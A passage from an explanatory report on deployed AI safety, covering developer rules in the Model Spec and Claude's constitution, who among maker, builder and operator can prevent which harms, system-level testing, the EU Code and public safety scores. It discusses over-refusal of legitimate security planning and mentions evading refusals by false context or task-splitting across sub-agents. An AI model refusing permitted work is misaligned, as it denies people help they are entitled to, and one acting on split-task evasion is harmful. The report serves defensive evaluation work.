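In nine further challenges, models had to plan an assessment of a real website but not carry it out. Six models never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time. Jones and colleagues find this troubling, but security staff routinely plan such assessments, so these results are weaker evidence of bad judgement than those in the table.

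### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat the builder of an application, whom OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic calls the operator. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules take priority, followed by the builder's instructions and then the user's. A builder can change many of the model's defaults but cannot override the firmest limits. OpenAI acknowledged in that version that people might get harmful help by giving false context or splitting a task into parts. It argued that a model trained to suspect everyone would be much less useful, and said the model's behaviour was not its only defence.

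OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new section on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority essentially unchanged but points out two additions that matter for agents. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The second rule would help when an agent mistakes a live system for a test.

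Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but should require more justification as the possible harm grows. Anthropic lists a model's limited knowledge of its setting among the main causes of unsafe behaviour. When Claude cannot tell who is sending a message, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the response that works best across the whole group. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity, to supply context it would otherwise lack.

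Mowshowitz says OpenAI's approach relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character. The difference matters less for a sub-agent that sees only one harmless-looking part of a task. Nearly everyone who sends that part is honest, so a model that followed Anthropic's method perfectly would answer it, and one that followed OpenAI's rules probably would too.

Both documents describe what the developer wants, which may differ from what the model does. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who work at OpenAI, call the Model Spec a "north star" and have released tests of how closely models follow it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that outside guidance is scarce. Mowshowitz adds that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with hard cases.

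### Who can prevent what

Suppose one company trains the model behind the contract assistant, a software firm builds the assistant, and a manufacturer operates it for its staff. Anthropic's term "operator" can cover both the software firm and the manufacturer. Each of the three companies can prevent different failures, regardless of who is legally liable.

The model's developer controls refusal training and can look for misuse across many customers, but it can't know whether a particular employee is allowed to read a particular contract. The manufacturer using the assistant does know, so it should set the permissions, decide who receives alerts and give staff someone to contact when the assistant wrongly refuses.

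The software firm chooses the instructions and tools and decides how to divide the work, so it can make sure that sub-agents know the purpose of the job and that a person approves risky actions. The maker's refusal training cannot replace these decisions, because the maker does not know which tools the firm will connect.

A harmful action can get through when each party relies on another to stop it. In the GAP study, for example, Claude once relied on the tools' own access controls, but a builder who had relied on the model to refuse might not have installed any. The three companies therefore need to agree which of them will stop each kind of harmful action.

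### Testing the finished system

A maker's safety results come from its own tests of the model, and a builder's scaffold can change those results a lot or hardly at all. The chemistry study by Lee and colleagues found both outcomes with the same model, so a builder cannot predict the scaffold's effect from the model's results alone.

A builder should therefore send the same requests to the base model and to the complete product, with simulated tools in place of real ones. The requests should include harmful ones and legitimate ones that closely resemble them. For each run, the builder should record the model's response, the tool calls it attempted, the calls the software blocked and the final outcome. Comparing the product with the base model shows whether a failure comes from the model or from something the builder added and can change.

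Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If 50 independent harmful requests lead to no harmful action, the system could still take a harmful action on about 6% of such requests, because a system with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 requests with no harmful action.

The builder should repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools, because in the studies described earlier, changing any one of these could alter how safely a system behaved. A model can also change without the builder doing anything. OpenAI's changelog lists model names that end in "latest", which presumably point to a newer version when one comes out. A builder who uses a fixed version can test the next one before switching.

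### What the EU Code asks

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses the difference between a bare model and one in a scaffold. Its safety chapter is for makers of the most capable models, those that EU law treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. They have to consider the products they plan to put the model in and, where they know of them, the ways people already use similar models. They also agree to match the skill and effort of realistic misusers in their evaluations.

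Signatories must also update their safety reports when a model's abilities or use change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or become part of new products. This resembles the retesting that builders need to do, but the duty falls on the model's maker, which can test a typical office assistant but not every assistant its customers will build. The code also sets no limit on the rate of harmful compliance or on mistaken refusals, so a company could follow it and still sell a model that refuses to help many defenders.

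### What a public safety score tells a buyer

On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five evaluations of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The firm has left malicious tool calls for a later version, along with privacy and other subjects that depend heavily on context.

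Those are serious omissions for someone buying the contract assistant. The main danger is that it will email a confidential document to the wrong person, a tool call whose harm depends on context. A high score would show that the model reliably refuses some of the worst requests, even under common jailbreaks, but not what the assistant does with the manufacturer's contracts.

The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, so models with the same score can behave quite differently. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much (the actual weights may differ), a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 86%. A hospital's security team might strongly prefer the second model, and the operator of a public homework helper the first. Buyers should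 look at the two rates separately, especially since Gringras found that an overall safety score may not rank models reliably.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reasonably approximates what a determined misuser would face. But a company's product built on an open model with a good classifier may be safer than the model's score suggests, and a closed model's score may partly reflect its maker's filters.

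Other public scores have similar limits. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses single artificial prompts, and a good grade means only that a system seems no riskier than a reference group of available models. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists *XSTest*, a common test of over-refusal, as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a similar name to the new one but grades companies, not models.

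A buyer can use these scores to shortlist models. Before choosing a product, the buyer should ask the builder for test results from the complete system, with the date and the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and then run some of the company's own ordinary and forbidden tasks through the system.
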